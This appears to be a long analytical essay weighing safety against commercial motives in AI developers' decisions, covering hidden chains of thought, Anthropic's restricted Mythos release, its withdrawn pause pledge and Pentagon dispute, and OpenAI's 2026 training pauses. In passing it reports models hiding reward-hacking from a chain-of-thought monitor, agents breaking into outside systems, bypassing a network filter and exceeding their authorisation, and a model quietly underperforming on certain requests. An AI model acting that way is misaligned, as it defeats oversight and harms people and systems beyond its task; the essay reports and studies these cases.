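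OpenAI's safety argument for hiding the chain of thought had two steps. First, the company hoped to read the chain of thought for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not want to train it to keep its reasoning polite or compliant with policy. Second, untrained reasoning may contain objectionable material, which OpenAI did not want to show to customers. The first step supports leaving the reasoning untrained, but the case for hiding it depends on the second, and a company could instead have displayed the text with a warning.

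The competitive argument for hiding the chains of thought is simply that showing them would make distillation easier, because a model trained to copy the original learns more from them than from the answers alone.

OpenAI's later conduct supports the first step of the safety argument. In March 2025 its researchers published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They had used one model to read another's chain of thought, and caught the second model cheating on programming tasks. When they trained that model to avoid thoughts about cheating, it often kept cheating without mentioning it. The wish to monitor was evidently more than a pretext, because OpenAI did the monitoring and found a reason not to train the chain of thought.

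The later evidence points more towards a commercial motive for hiding the reasoning text. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and displayed its full reasoning. Within days Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said in a public question session that OpenAI would soon show much more. He said that showing everything would lead to competitive distillation, but that users wanted it. In early February OpenAI introduced more detailed summaries, produced after a filter had removed unsafe content. It made this change after the competition had changed, though the danger of displaying raw reasoning was the same as before. The filter shows that OpenAI was still concerned about unsafe content, but with that content removed, the remaining reason to withhold the rest from customers was competitive.

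OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, allow a comparison between products. Their weights were open, so anyone could download and run them and read their chains of thought. OpenAI had left this reasoning untrained too, and advised developers not to show it to users unfiltered. The content was as likely to be objectionable as before, but OpenAI had much less to lose from copying, since it was giving away the whole model. OpenAI could not choose to hide the reasoning once it released the weights, but its concern about exposing people to raw reasoning was evidently not strong enough to prevent the release.

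Anthropic displayed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. With its Claude 4 models in May, it began summarizing longer reasoning and told developers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. This arrangement does more to control copying than to protect readers.

The answer therefore differs between two parts of OpenAI's policy. Safety was probably the decisive reason for leaving the chain of thought untrained. OpenAI probably would not have hidden it from customers without the competitive reason, which may have been enough on its own.

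### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and set the price at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

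Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives the official reason for restricting the model's release, which was "largely" its skill at cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, so Anthropic gave it to defenders first, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. According to a footnote, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic's executives therefore weren't simply following that policy, so their own reasons matter more.

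A draft blog post that Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store gives evidence for a second reason. Nolan (2026) described the draft on 26 March in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. In the draft, Anthropic warned of a wave of AI-driven attacks and proposed giving defenders a head start, but it also called the model expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. According to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, Anthropic also wrote there that it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". Claude's reliability had already slipped because demand was growing faster than the company's server capacity.

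Anthropic had been considering publishing the draft, so it is hardly a private admission. But someone at the company wrote it before sceptics brought up computing power, and mentioned both obstacles in it.

The fullest version of the rival explanation is Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, by the analyst Ben Thompson. He argued that chips serving Mythos could not serve customers of Anthropic's existing models, and that a narrow release also protected the company's prices by making distillation harder. Thompson did not think the security concern was invented, and he supported using the model to fix software before attackers could exploit it.

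Others who took up the explanation had interests of their own. Ghaffary's *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* reports that OpenAI cited Thompson's analysis in a note to its investors. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had ended 2025 with 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity, compared with OpenAI's 1.9. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more organisations access to the model, The Edge Singapore reported. Officials reportedly feared that more users would slow the model down for the government. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, was among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors.

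In a reply about the proposed expansion, Anthropic said that "compute is not a constraint" (quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). This is compatible with the leaked draft, because serving 120 organisations is much easier than serving the public. The draft is harder to reconcile with the company's position, as described by Lee (2026) in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, that safety was the only motive. A shortage of computing power is a credible rival explanation for why the public had to wait.

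A shortage of chips does not explain the terms of the restricted release nearly as well. A company that was only short of chips could have raised the price until demand fell, or sold access to the highest bidders for any purpose. Anthropic instead limited the model to defensive work and chose partners whose software many other people depend on. It also offered $100 million in credits, which encouraged use of a model that was supposedly too expensive to serve. The credits are weaker evidence, though, because they equal only about 0.5% of the $19 billion in annualised sales that The Information reported, and several partners were also Anthropic's cloud suppliers.

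The next releases came close to a controlled comparison. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with guardrails, to the general public and kept Mythos 5, a less restricted version, for vetted partners. It has continued this division since. Anthropic states on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. The two should cost about the same to run, so a shortage of chips can't explain why the public may buy one and not the other. The restriction varies with the hazard, so safety looks like the decisive motive.

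That finding doesn't necessarily apply to the spring, when the public had no version at all. In October Amodei said that general release had waited for stronger cyber safeguards, and that Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months, according to Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*. He was answering a critic in public, so he had an interest in presenting the delay as a sacrifice. If he is right about the safeguards and the draft was right about the cost, either obstacle alone would have been enough to prevent a general release in April. It would help to know which one Anthropic overcame first. Google and Broadcom were not due to supply a large amount of computing power until 2027, so the company must have found other capacity or made the model cheaper to run, but when it did so is not public.

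Publicity is the other proposed motive. Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" and compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million (interview reported in HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*). He runs Anthropic's main competitor, and he conceded that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry with less of a commercial stake, points in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* to the jump in Anthropic's valuation after the announcement and to how soon the danger seemed to pass. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) notes that the June release came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares.

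The speed of the release is weaker evidence than Marcus suggests, because the version Anthropic released in June had guardrails and the April model did not. Someone soon found a way around the guardrails, and a US government order led Anthropic to disable both versions for a time. That interruption is no evidence of Anthropic's motives, since the company was complying with the order. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, makes the best argument against a publicity stunt: the world's largest technology and security firms were testing the model and would have exposed a bluff. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger, but it doesn't rule out exaggeration. Publicity may well have influenced how Anthropic described the model, but there is little evidence that it was a reason for withholding the model, beyond the fact that the company benefited.

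In June, Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety reasons, and that the resulting policies always happen to suit its business. If that were always true, no comparison could separate the two motives. The division between Fable and Mythos is one exception, since Anthropic could presumably sell the unrestricted model to many more customers. A different safeguard on Fable fits his description better. At launch, Anthropic made the model less effective, without telling users, when they asked for help developing advanced language models. After complaints, it agreed to pass such requests openly to an older model instead.

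Anthropic's stated concern was that it might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Those developers are also its competitors, so the test would be whether Anthropic lifted the restriction for a competitor whose safeguards were as good as its own.

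## What the cost of a safety measure shows

When observers can't tell two motives apart by comparison, they often look at what a safety measure cost the company. A developer that gives up sales for a safeguard seems more likely to care about safety than one whose safeguard was free. This inference is sound only if a company that didn't care about safety would have refused to give up those sales, which depends on what each kind of company stood to gain.

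### When only a committed firm would pay

A costly signal is an act that reveals commitment because it would not have been worthwhile for an uncommitted actor. The economist Michael Spence popularized the idea in 1973, using education as his example. Employers can't observe ability directly, but if studying is harder for less able people, a degree can identify abler people even if the course taught them nothing useful. Political scientists apply the same reasoning to governments. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* notes that bad outcomes, including war, can follow when nobody can send a credible signal.

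Suppose two AI developers are each considering delaying a model by three months, which would cost each $6 million in sales. The committed firm values preventing the harm at $4 million, so its net cost is $2 million. The uncommitted firm doesn't care about the harm, so its net cost is the full $6 million. A firm that delays also gains a reputation for safety, which attracts customers and recruits and is worth the same to both firms. Each firm delays if the reputation is worth more than its net cost.

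| Value of the reputation | Committed firm | Uncommitted firm | What an observer can infer from a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Releases on time | Releases on time | Neither firm delays |
| $4 million | Delays and gains $2 million | Releases on time | The firm is committed |
| $8 million | Delays and gains $6 million | Delays and gains $2 million | Nothing |

A delay distinguishes the committed firm from the indifferent one only if the reputation is worth between $2 million and $6 million. If it is worth less, even the committed firm releases on time, so a firm that doesn't delay isn't necessarily indifferent to safety.

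Observers seldom know what the reputation is worth. An observer might think $4 million and $8 million equally likely, and start with even odds that the firm is committed. A committed firm would delay in both cases and an uncommitted firm in only one, so after seeing a delay the observer should put the chance of commitment at two in three.

The more the public rewards caution, the less a cautious act reveals about the firm. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists this kind of drift among the problems with such signals, since their meaning can shift in response to perverse incentives. It also lists fakeability, meaning how easily someone can send the signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. Delays are easy to fake because a company whose model is late for ordinary reasons can say it is being careful.

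Even a cost that an uncommitted firm would refuse to pay shows only how strong a motive is, not which motive it is. The committed firm would behave the same way if its $4 million were the cost of lawsuits that a delay would avert. Investments also cost money at first. A firm that gives up $6 million in sales to gain a reputation worth $8 million is investing, much as it would be if it built a factory.

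How much the cost of a safety measure reveals about a developer's motives depends on who bore it, because executives sacrifice less when they spend other people's money. It also depends on whether they knew the cost in advance, because an unforeseen loss isn't evidence of what anyone was willing to give up, and on whether they could reverse the measure once the losses began. Finally, it depends on what a purely commercial firm would have done in the same position.

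### Four kinds of costly signal

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied signalling theory to AI. Its main concern was that governments and companies might misread one another and escalate a conflict by accident. It took four types of signal from the academic literature and illustrated them mostly with public policies, but each has an equivalent for an AI developer:

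- Tying hands. The developer makes a public commitment that it would pay a price for breaking, such as a promise to test every model before release.
- Sunk costs. It pays at the start, whatever happens later, for instance by building a testing facility.
- Installment costs. It takes on payments that fall due in the future, such as the expense of letting outside inspectors in every year.
- Reducible costs. It pays at the start but can earn the money back, as with research that makes models easier to understand and perhaps also better products.

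Reducible costs are investments, so the more reliably they pay off, the weaker they are as evidence of a safety motive.

CSET defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will be penalized if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, because the sender has already incurred sunk costs whether or not it backs down. It also leaves out the comparison with an uncommitted sender. An expensive testing facility is not informative if every large developer would build one anyway to improve its products. CSET warned that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

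### Holding back Claude in 2022

One of CSET's case studies compared OpenAI and Anthropic. CSET was unimpressed by the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4. By then, the launch of ChatGPT had already set off a rush among competitors. CSET thought Anthropic had sent a stronger signal by holding back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. It argued that Anthropic had accepted the loss of future revenue to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused, and it classed the lost revenue as an installment cost.

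Helen Toner, one of the paper's three authors, was then on OpenAI's board. The New York Times reported that Altman had complained to her about the comparison in the weeks before the board dismissed him. As a board member, she had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, but almost all the evidence for her interpretation comes from Anthropic.

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, adds that Amodei feared setting off a race, and estimates that the decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In a 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei called the decision "very commercially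 expensive" and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. He thought the decision had probably gained the world a few months.

The billions are visible mainly in hindsight. In 2022 hardly anyone knew how popular chatbots would become, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November as a free "research preview". The loss that matters is the one Anthropic's leaders expected when they decided. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune, but Perrigo conducted his interviews about two years later.

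A second objection is that Anthropic didn't explain the delay publicly until March 2023, the month it launched Claude, so outsiders could not have read it as a signal in 2022. But the silence is slight evidence that Anthropic didn't delay only to look responsible, since a company with that motive would have wanted people to notice at the time.

CSET also wrote that Anthropic was not trying to recoup its losses through a larger market share. Perrigo's profile gives some reason to doubt this. Many people in AI safety took the delay as proof that Anthropic put safety ahead of money, and the company kept most of that reputation while it raised more than $7 billion. Jack Clark, by then its policy chief, told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". The company's prospectus later also presented safety as a selling point. If the founders already expected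 in 2022 that safety would make money, the cost was reducible.

Money may also explain why the delay ended. A commenter under a copy of *Anthropic core views on AI safety* recalled that Claude's first limited deployment came about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that was Anthropic's biggest funder, and about a month before an investment by Google. But FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, so the dates fit equally well with Amodei's account that Anthropic could release its model once another company had started the race. Anscombe's test would lead us to expect a release at that point from someone who sincerely wanted to prevent a race, because holding Claude back could no longer prevent one.

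The delay hurt Anthropic's founders, staff and early investors, though some of those investors had backed the company because they worried about AI, so they may have approved. Anthropic could end the delay at any time but could not recover the lead it had lost. A purely commercial firm might also have waited. Google held back a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, and its executives told staff in December 2022 that a company of its size had more reputation to lose than a startup. That reason hardly applied to Anthropic, which had about 50 employees and few customers. A commercial startup in its position would probably have released Claude unless it wasn't ready, so the delay is moderately good evidence that Anthropic's leaders feared a race.

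The 2022 delay is poor evidence of a lasting policy. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as the most capable public system at the time by some measures. Observers who inferred a standing rule from the delay were wrong, whatever the leaders had said privately.

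### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made a standing rule in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not comply with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

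In CSET's terms, Anthropic had tied its hands. Such a promise costs little until its conditions arise. If a firm thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that it will have to give up $500 million, its promise has an expected cost of $10 million. The expected cost is lower if the firm expects to withdraw the promise before the conditions arise.

Anthropic's staff seem to have believed that the company would not back out of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A commenter on the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them as Ulysses was bound to the mast, so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the 2026 revision, conceded in the post that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

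The revision took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the revision the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic's main argument, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is that the danger to society depends on what developers do collectively. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

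In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic added that its thresholds had been much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show the risk was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

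The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will follow the recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. It also promised regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances, and a published list of safety goals that it describes as nonbinding.

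thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the abandoned commitments as a matter of trust. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was harsher. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the pledge was in force when investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion and gone by the time they valued it at $380 billion, though its author concedes that a timeline can't show what people intended.

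Anthropic's collective-action argument predates 2026. *Core views*, published six months before the pledge, had already warned that too much caution could leave safety-minded researchers far behind the leading systems, but Anthropic made the pledge anyway. By 2026, it had learned that governments would not soon impose similar rules on its competitors and that the next set of safeguards would be very expensive. A critic can fairly say that Anthropic came to find the argument persuasive when the pledge was about to become expensive to keep.

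The pledge never led Anthropic to pause. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen. It had paid for the safeguards that the policy required for its existing models, but described those costs as reasonable. When it withdrew the pledge, some of the harm fell on people outside the leadership, such as employees who had taken jobs there because of the pledge. In 2023 Anthropic could foresee that a pause would be expensive, but it also knew that it could rewrite its own policy.

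Anthropic kept its pledge to pause while it required no sacrifice and dropped it before it took effect. A purely commercial firm would do this, but so would a firm that sincerely came to believe that pausing alone would make the world more dangerous. The way Anthropic withdrew the pledge is slight evidence of sincerity. It could have kept the pledge and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that they never required a pause. It considered this, rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and accepted criticism for withdrawing the pledge. However, a company that may soon sell shares to the public also has a legal reason to withdraw a promise it doesn't expect to keep.

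### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week that it withdrew the pledge, Anthropic accepted a much larger risk over two other restrictions. In July 2025 it had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, under terms that did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 26 February 2026, Amodei publicly refused, acknowledging in the same statement that the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

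The Pentagon carried out the threat. The law behind the "supply chain risk" label allows it to exclude companies from certain contracts if they might expose military systems to enemy infiltration. According to Gulf Times' *Anthropic has strong case against Pentagon blacklisting*, the Pentagon had never used that law against an American company. Anthropic sued on 9 March in two federal courts, arguing that the government had violated its First Amendment rights and exceeded the law's scope (OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026)).

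The likely cost depended on how widely the label applied. Hegseth had said that defence contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, but Fortune reported that most legal experts thought the statute didn't support this. Anthropic said the formal notice covered only work on defence contracts. In court papers that TechRound describes, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in Pentagon-related revenue were at risk that year, and that the company could lose up to $5 billion in sales if the government discouraged other firms from dealing with it. Another executive wrote that customers had paused negotiations, cancelled meetings or demanded escape clauses.

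These estimates are probably towards the high end, because a company asking a court to block a government action has to show that it is suffering serious harm. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* put Anthropic's revenue at almost $20 billion a year at the time. The contract it was nearly certain to lose was worth about 1% of that, and Rao's worst case was about a quarter. Anthropic's leaders therefore knew they would suffer a small loss and might suffer a very large one. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026) noted that by August the company was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. The worst case evidently hadn't happened, but nobody could have counted on that in February.

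Shareholders, including the founders and many employees, bore most of the risk. Anthropic could have avoided the label by dropping its restrictions before the deadline. Afterwards it no longer controlled the outcome. Amodei described talks with the Pentagon as productive, but Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with him, replied that there were no active negotiations. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a national security directive in June told agencies to end contracts with any AI company that limits how the government uses its products. That made similar restrictions more expensive for every developer.

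Of the measures discussed here, Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the hardest to explain by revenue, because a purely commercial firm would most likely have accepted them. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that OpenAI struck a deal with the department after the dispute, but OpenAI said its agreement preserved similar limits, so the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic did win public sympathy, and within days Claude's app reached the top of Apple's download chart. A firm might foresee some of this, but risking billions of dollars for it would be reckless.

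A commentary in Fortune objected that Anthropic was demanding a "contractual veto power" over conduct that was already illegal, and that nobody had elected Amodei. If the conduct was already illegal, the restrictions protected the public less than Anthropic suggested, but it would also be harder to see what the company stood to gain commercially by insisting on them.

The refusal shows that something mattered more to Anthropic's leaders than the revenue, but not that it was safety. Amodei did give a safety reason for the restriction on weapons, saying that current models are too unreliable to choose targets alone, but his reason for the restriction on surveillance was civil liberties. The leaders may also have feared losing employees who had joined for the company's principles, or may have disliked being threatened.

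### The pauses and shelved models of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. Kahn reports that OpenAI disclosed in August that it had responded by tightening security and pausing training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models the company meant to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

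A second, broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an agent that bypassed a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI stopped other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with access to tools. Later that month Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

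Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also claimed to have put safety before speed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited the launch delay while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

| Measure | Who bore the cost | Known in advance? | Reversible? | What a purely commercial firm would have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
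| OpenAI's August pause | Shareholders, and staff whose projects waited | Mostly, since it was short | Yes, and OpenAI resumed training | Paused at least the work that resembled the failed test |
| OpenAI's September pause | The same, plus researchers who relied on the models | No, since it had no fixed end | Yes, when OpenAI judged its safeguards adequate | Paused, but perhaps less broadly |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Shareholders and waiting customers | Roughly, from expected sales | Yes, if a later version passed the tests | Probably held it back until it was reliable |
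| Meta's Muse delay | Shareholders, if the model would otherwise have been ready | Unclear | Yes | Delayed it if the flaws threatened sales or invited lawsuits |

After a break-in at another company, even a developer with no interest in public safety would want to stop and find out what had gone wrong, because a second break-in could bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. The pauses are therefore evidence of a safety motive only to the extent that they went further than those risks required. The August pause probably didn't go much further. OpenAI began to release its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run, so the pause can't have delayed that launch much.

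The September pause was a larger sacrifice. AI developers use their best models to write code and run experiments, so OpenAI slowed its own research while its competitors could continue. A firm worried only about lawsuits might have let staff keep using the models under supervision. But OpenAI had just had several embarrassing incidents in a row, and it may have concluded that it couldn't supervise the models well enough to avoid another. If so, it had reason to pause both out of caution and out of self-interest.

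The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is ambiguous in the same way. An agent that exceeds its authority is dangerous, but it is also a bad product, because few companies would give it access to their files and accounts. Withholding a model that customers still wanted to buy, even though they knew about the flaw, would have revealed more about OpenAI's motives.

Meta's delay is the weakest evidence of the four. The example was useful to Zuckerberg because it suggested that companies can slow down on their own when they need to. To tell a costly delay from a product that was merely late, an outsider would need to know when Meta had planned to release the model, what its tests found, and whether the model was otherwise ready to sell.

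## What filings, policies and court exhibits can show

The documents that would settle such a question, like Meta's launch schedule, test results and internal messages, normally stay inside the company. Outsiders mostly have to work with what companies choose to publish, what the law requires them to file and what lawsuits make public. The people who wrote these records had particular readers in mind. Historians allow for this by asking how a document came to exist before relying on its contents, a practice called source criticism.

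### Questions to ask of a record

Five questions cover most of what matters about a record of a company's decision:

- Who wrote it? A launch announcement may be the work of a communications team that took no part in the decision.
- Who was meant to read it? Staff, customers, investors and judges want to hear different things.
- Did the author write it before or after the decision? Someone who writes afterwards can fit the reasons to how things turned out, as OpenAI may have done when it returned to GPT-2 in 2025.
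- What would a falsehood have cost the author?
- Who chose to release it, and what did they leave out?

The answers vary a good deal by type of record.

| Record | Intended reader | Cost of a falsehood | Who makes it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission statement in a charity's tax return | Tax authority | Perjury in principle, but it is hard to prove a goal false | The charity and the tax authority, by law |
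| Certificate of incorporation | The state and shareholders | Some shareholders can sue if directors ignore it | The state, on request |
| Prospectus | Investors | Lawsuits from people who bought shares | The company, by law |
| Safety policy | Customers, regulators, the public | Embarrassment and, in California, a fine | The company |
| Email or chat message | A colleague | Usually little | A leaker, a litigant or the company |
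| Private diary | Its author | None | Almost always someone else |
| Testimony | Judge and jury | Prosecution for perjury | The court |

No type of record is good evidence on every question. A diarist has little reason to lie, but a diary entry records only one person's state of mind on one evening. Penalties for false statements make people more careful only about claims that someone could disprove, and claims about motives are among the hardest to disprove. The Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million for materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how a large developer follows its safety framework. A recent framework is therefore better evidence of what the company does than one from 2023, but it is hardly better evidence of the company's motives.

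### Stated motives and their audience

The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940) that people usually state their motives when someone questions their conduct, and that they state the ones their audience will accept. Acceptable motives vary by setting, so a developer that restricts a model might tell the public that it fears misuse, investors that it is protecting an asset, and its engineers that there aren't enough chips. These explanations could all be true.

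Mills thought stated motives were more than cover, because they can influence what people do. Before acting, people often ask themselves how they could justify it, and they give up the idea if they have no acceptable answer. His example is a businessman who joins the Rotary Club and takes up its language of public service. Mills reasoned that if the man can't do business without that language, it is an important influence on what he does. Mills also thought that someone who plays a part for long enough may become what he at first only wanted to seem. An executive who has to justify every launch to her staff on safety grounds may cancel one that she can't justify, even if she personally cares only about revenue.

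A developer's stated reasons are therefore most informative when its audience did not want to hear them. One example is Sutskever's remark that competition was a more salient reason than safety for keeping GPT-4's details secret. Another is OpenAI's April 2025 addition to its Preparedness Framework, under which it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announced the change and judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Readers of a safety policy hope that the company's safeguards don't depend on what competitors do, so we can believe OpenAI when it says that they do.

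### How courts infer purpose from a record

On the day in January 1977 when it decided *Mt. Healthy*, the US Supreme Court also decided *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* A developer had wanted to build 190 homes for people with low and moderate incomes in a Chicago suburb where, at the last census, 27 of 64,000 residents were Black. The village had zoned the land for single-family houses and refused to change this. The Court held that a heavier effect on Black families was not enough to make the refusal unconstitutional. The challengers had to show that race was a motivating factor, and the Court listed the kinds of evidence that could help:

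- the effect of the decision, particularly if nothing but the suspected motive could explain it
- the historical background
- the sequence of events leading up to the decision
- departures from normal procedure, or from the considerations that usually decide such matters
- contemporary statements by the decision-makers, including minutes and reports

The Court said the sequence of events would have been suspicious if the village had always allowed apartments on the site and suddenly stopped when it heard about the integrated housing. In fact the site had been zoned for single-family homes since 1959, officials had followed their usual procedure, and their recorded comments were almost all about zoning. The village won on the constitutional question.

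The same factors apply to a change in a safety policy. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the security standard for the third of the company's AI Safety Levels. Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop theft by "sophisticated insiders", such as employees with access to systems that handle model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. Anthropic presented the change as a minor clarification, while Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, publicly criticised it as a quiet weakening.

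The strongest evidence for Greenblatt's suspicion is that Anthropic relaxed a requirement just before it had to meet it. The change looks less suspicious given that the company had revised the policy several times when no such deadline was near. The policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic skipped this. The timing also has an innocent explanation, since engineers often find out that a requirement is unworkable only when they try to implement it, which tends to happen shortly before the deadline. The most useful evidence would be the first message proposing the change, which Anthropic has not published. It would support Anthropic's account if its author wrote that the standard was badly drafted, and Greenblatt's suspicion if the author complained that the launch date was at risk.

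### What a deleted word can prove

Mission statements attract attention because outsiders can compare successive versions. As a charity, OpenAI has to describe its mission in an annual tax return, which it normally files late in the following year. In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison compared the statements in these returns in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

| Tax year | OpenAI's wording |
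|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans and capabilities openly |
| 2018 | Drops the sentence about working in a larger community and sharing openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Replaces "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI will now develop and deploy safe AI itself |
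| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence: to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

Critics noted that OpenAI's 2024 tax return dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. The removal doesn't prove that OpenAI stopped caring about safety, just as the word's addition in 2022 doesn't prove that the company started caring then. The first version of the statement already mentioned safe AI. The 2024 sentence is also nearly identical to the mission in OpenAI's charter of April 2018, which never contained "safely". Somebody at OpenAI may have replaced an old paragraph with the wording that the company used everywhere else.

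A more binding document from the same period supports the opposite conclusion. In October 2025, shortly before it filed the return, OpenAI finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit. To get the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it agreed that the directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The attorneys general insisted on this, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI wanted. But it shows that inferring a change of policy from one line in a tax form is risky.

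The other deletion in the 2024 tax filing, of the words about financial return, is easier to interpret because it matches what the company did. The restructuring gave investors ordinary shares in a business meant to make them money. The new wording reflects that change but doesn't show why OpenAI restructured.

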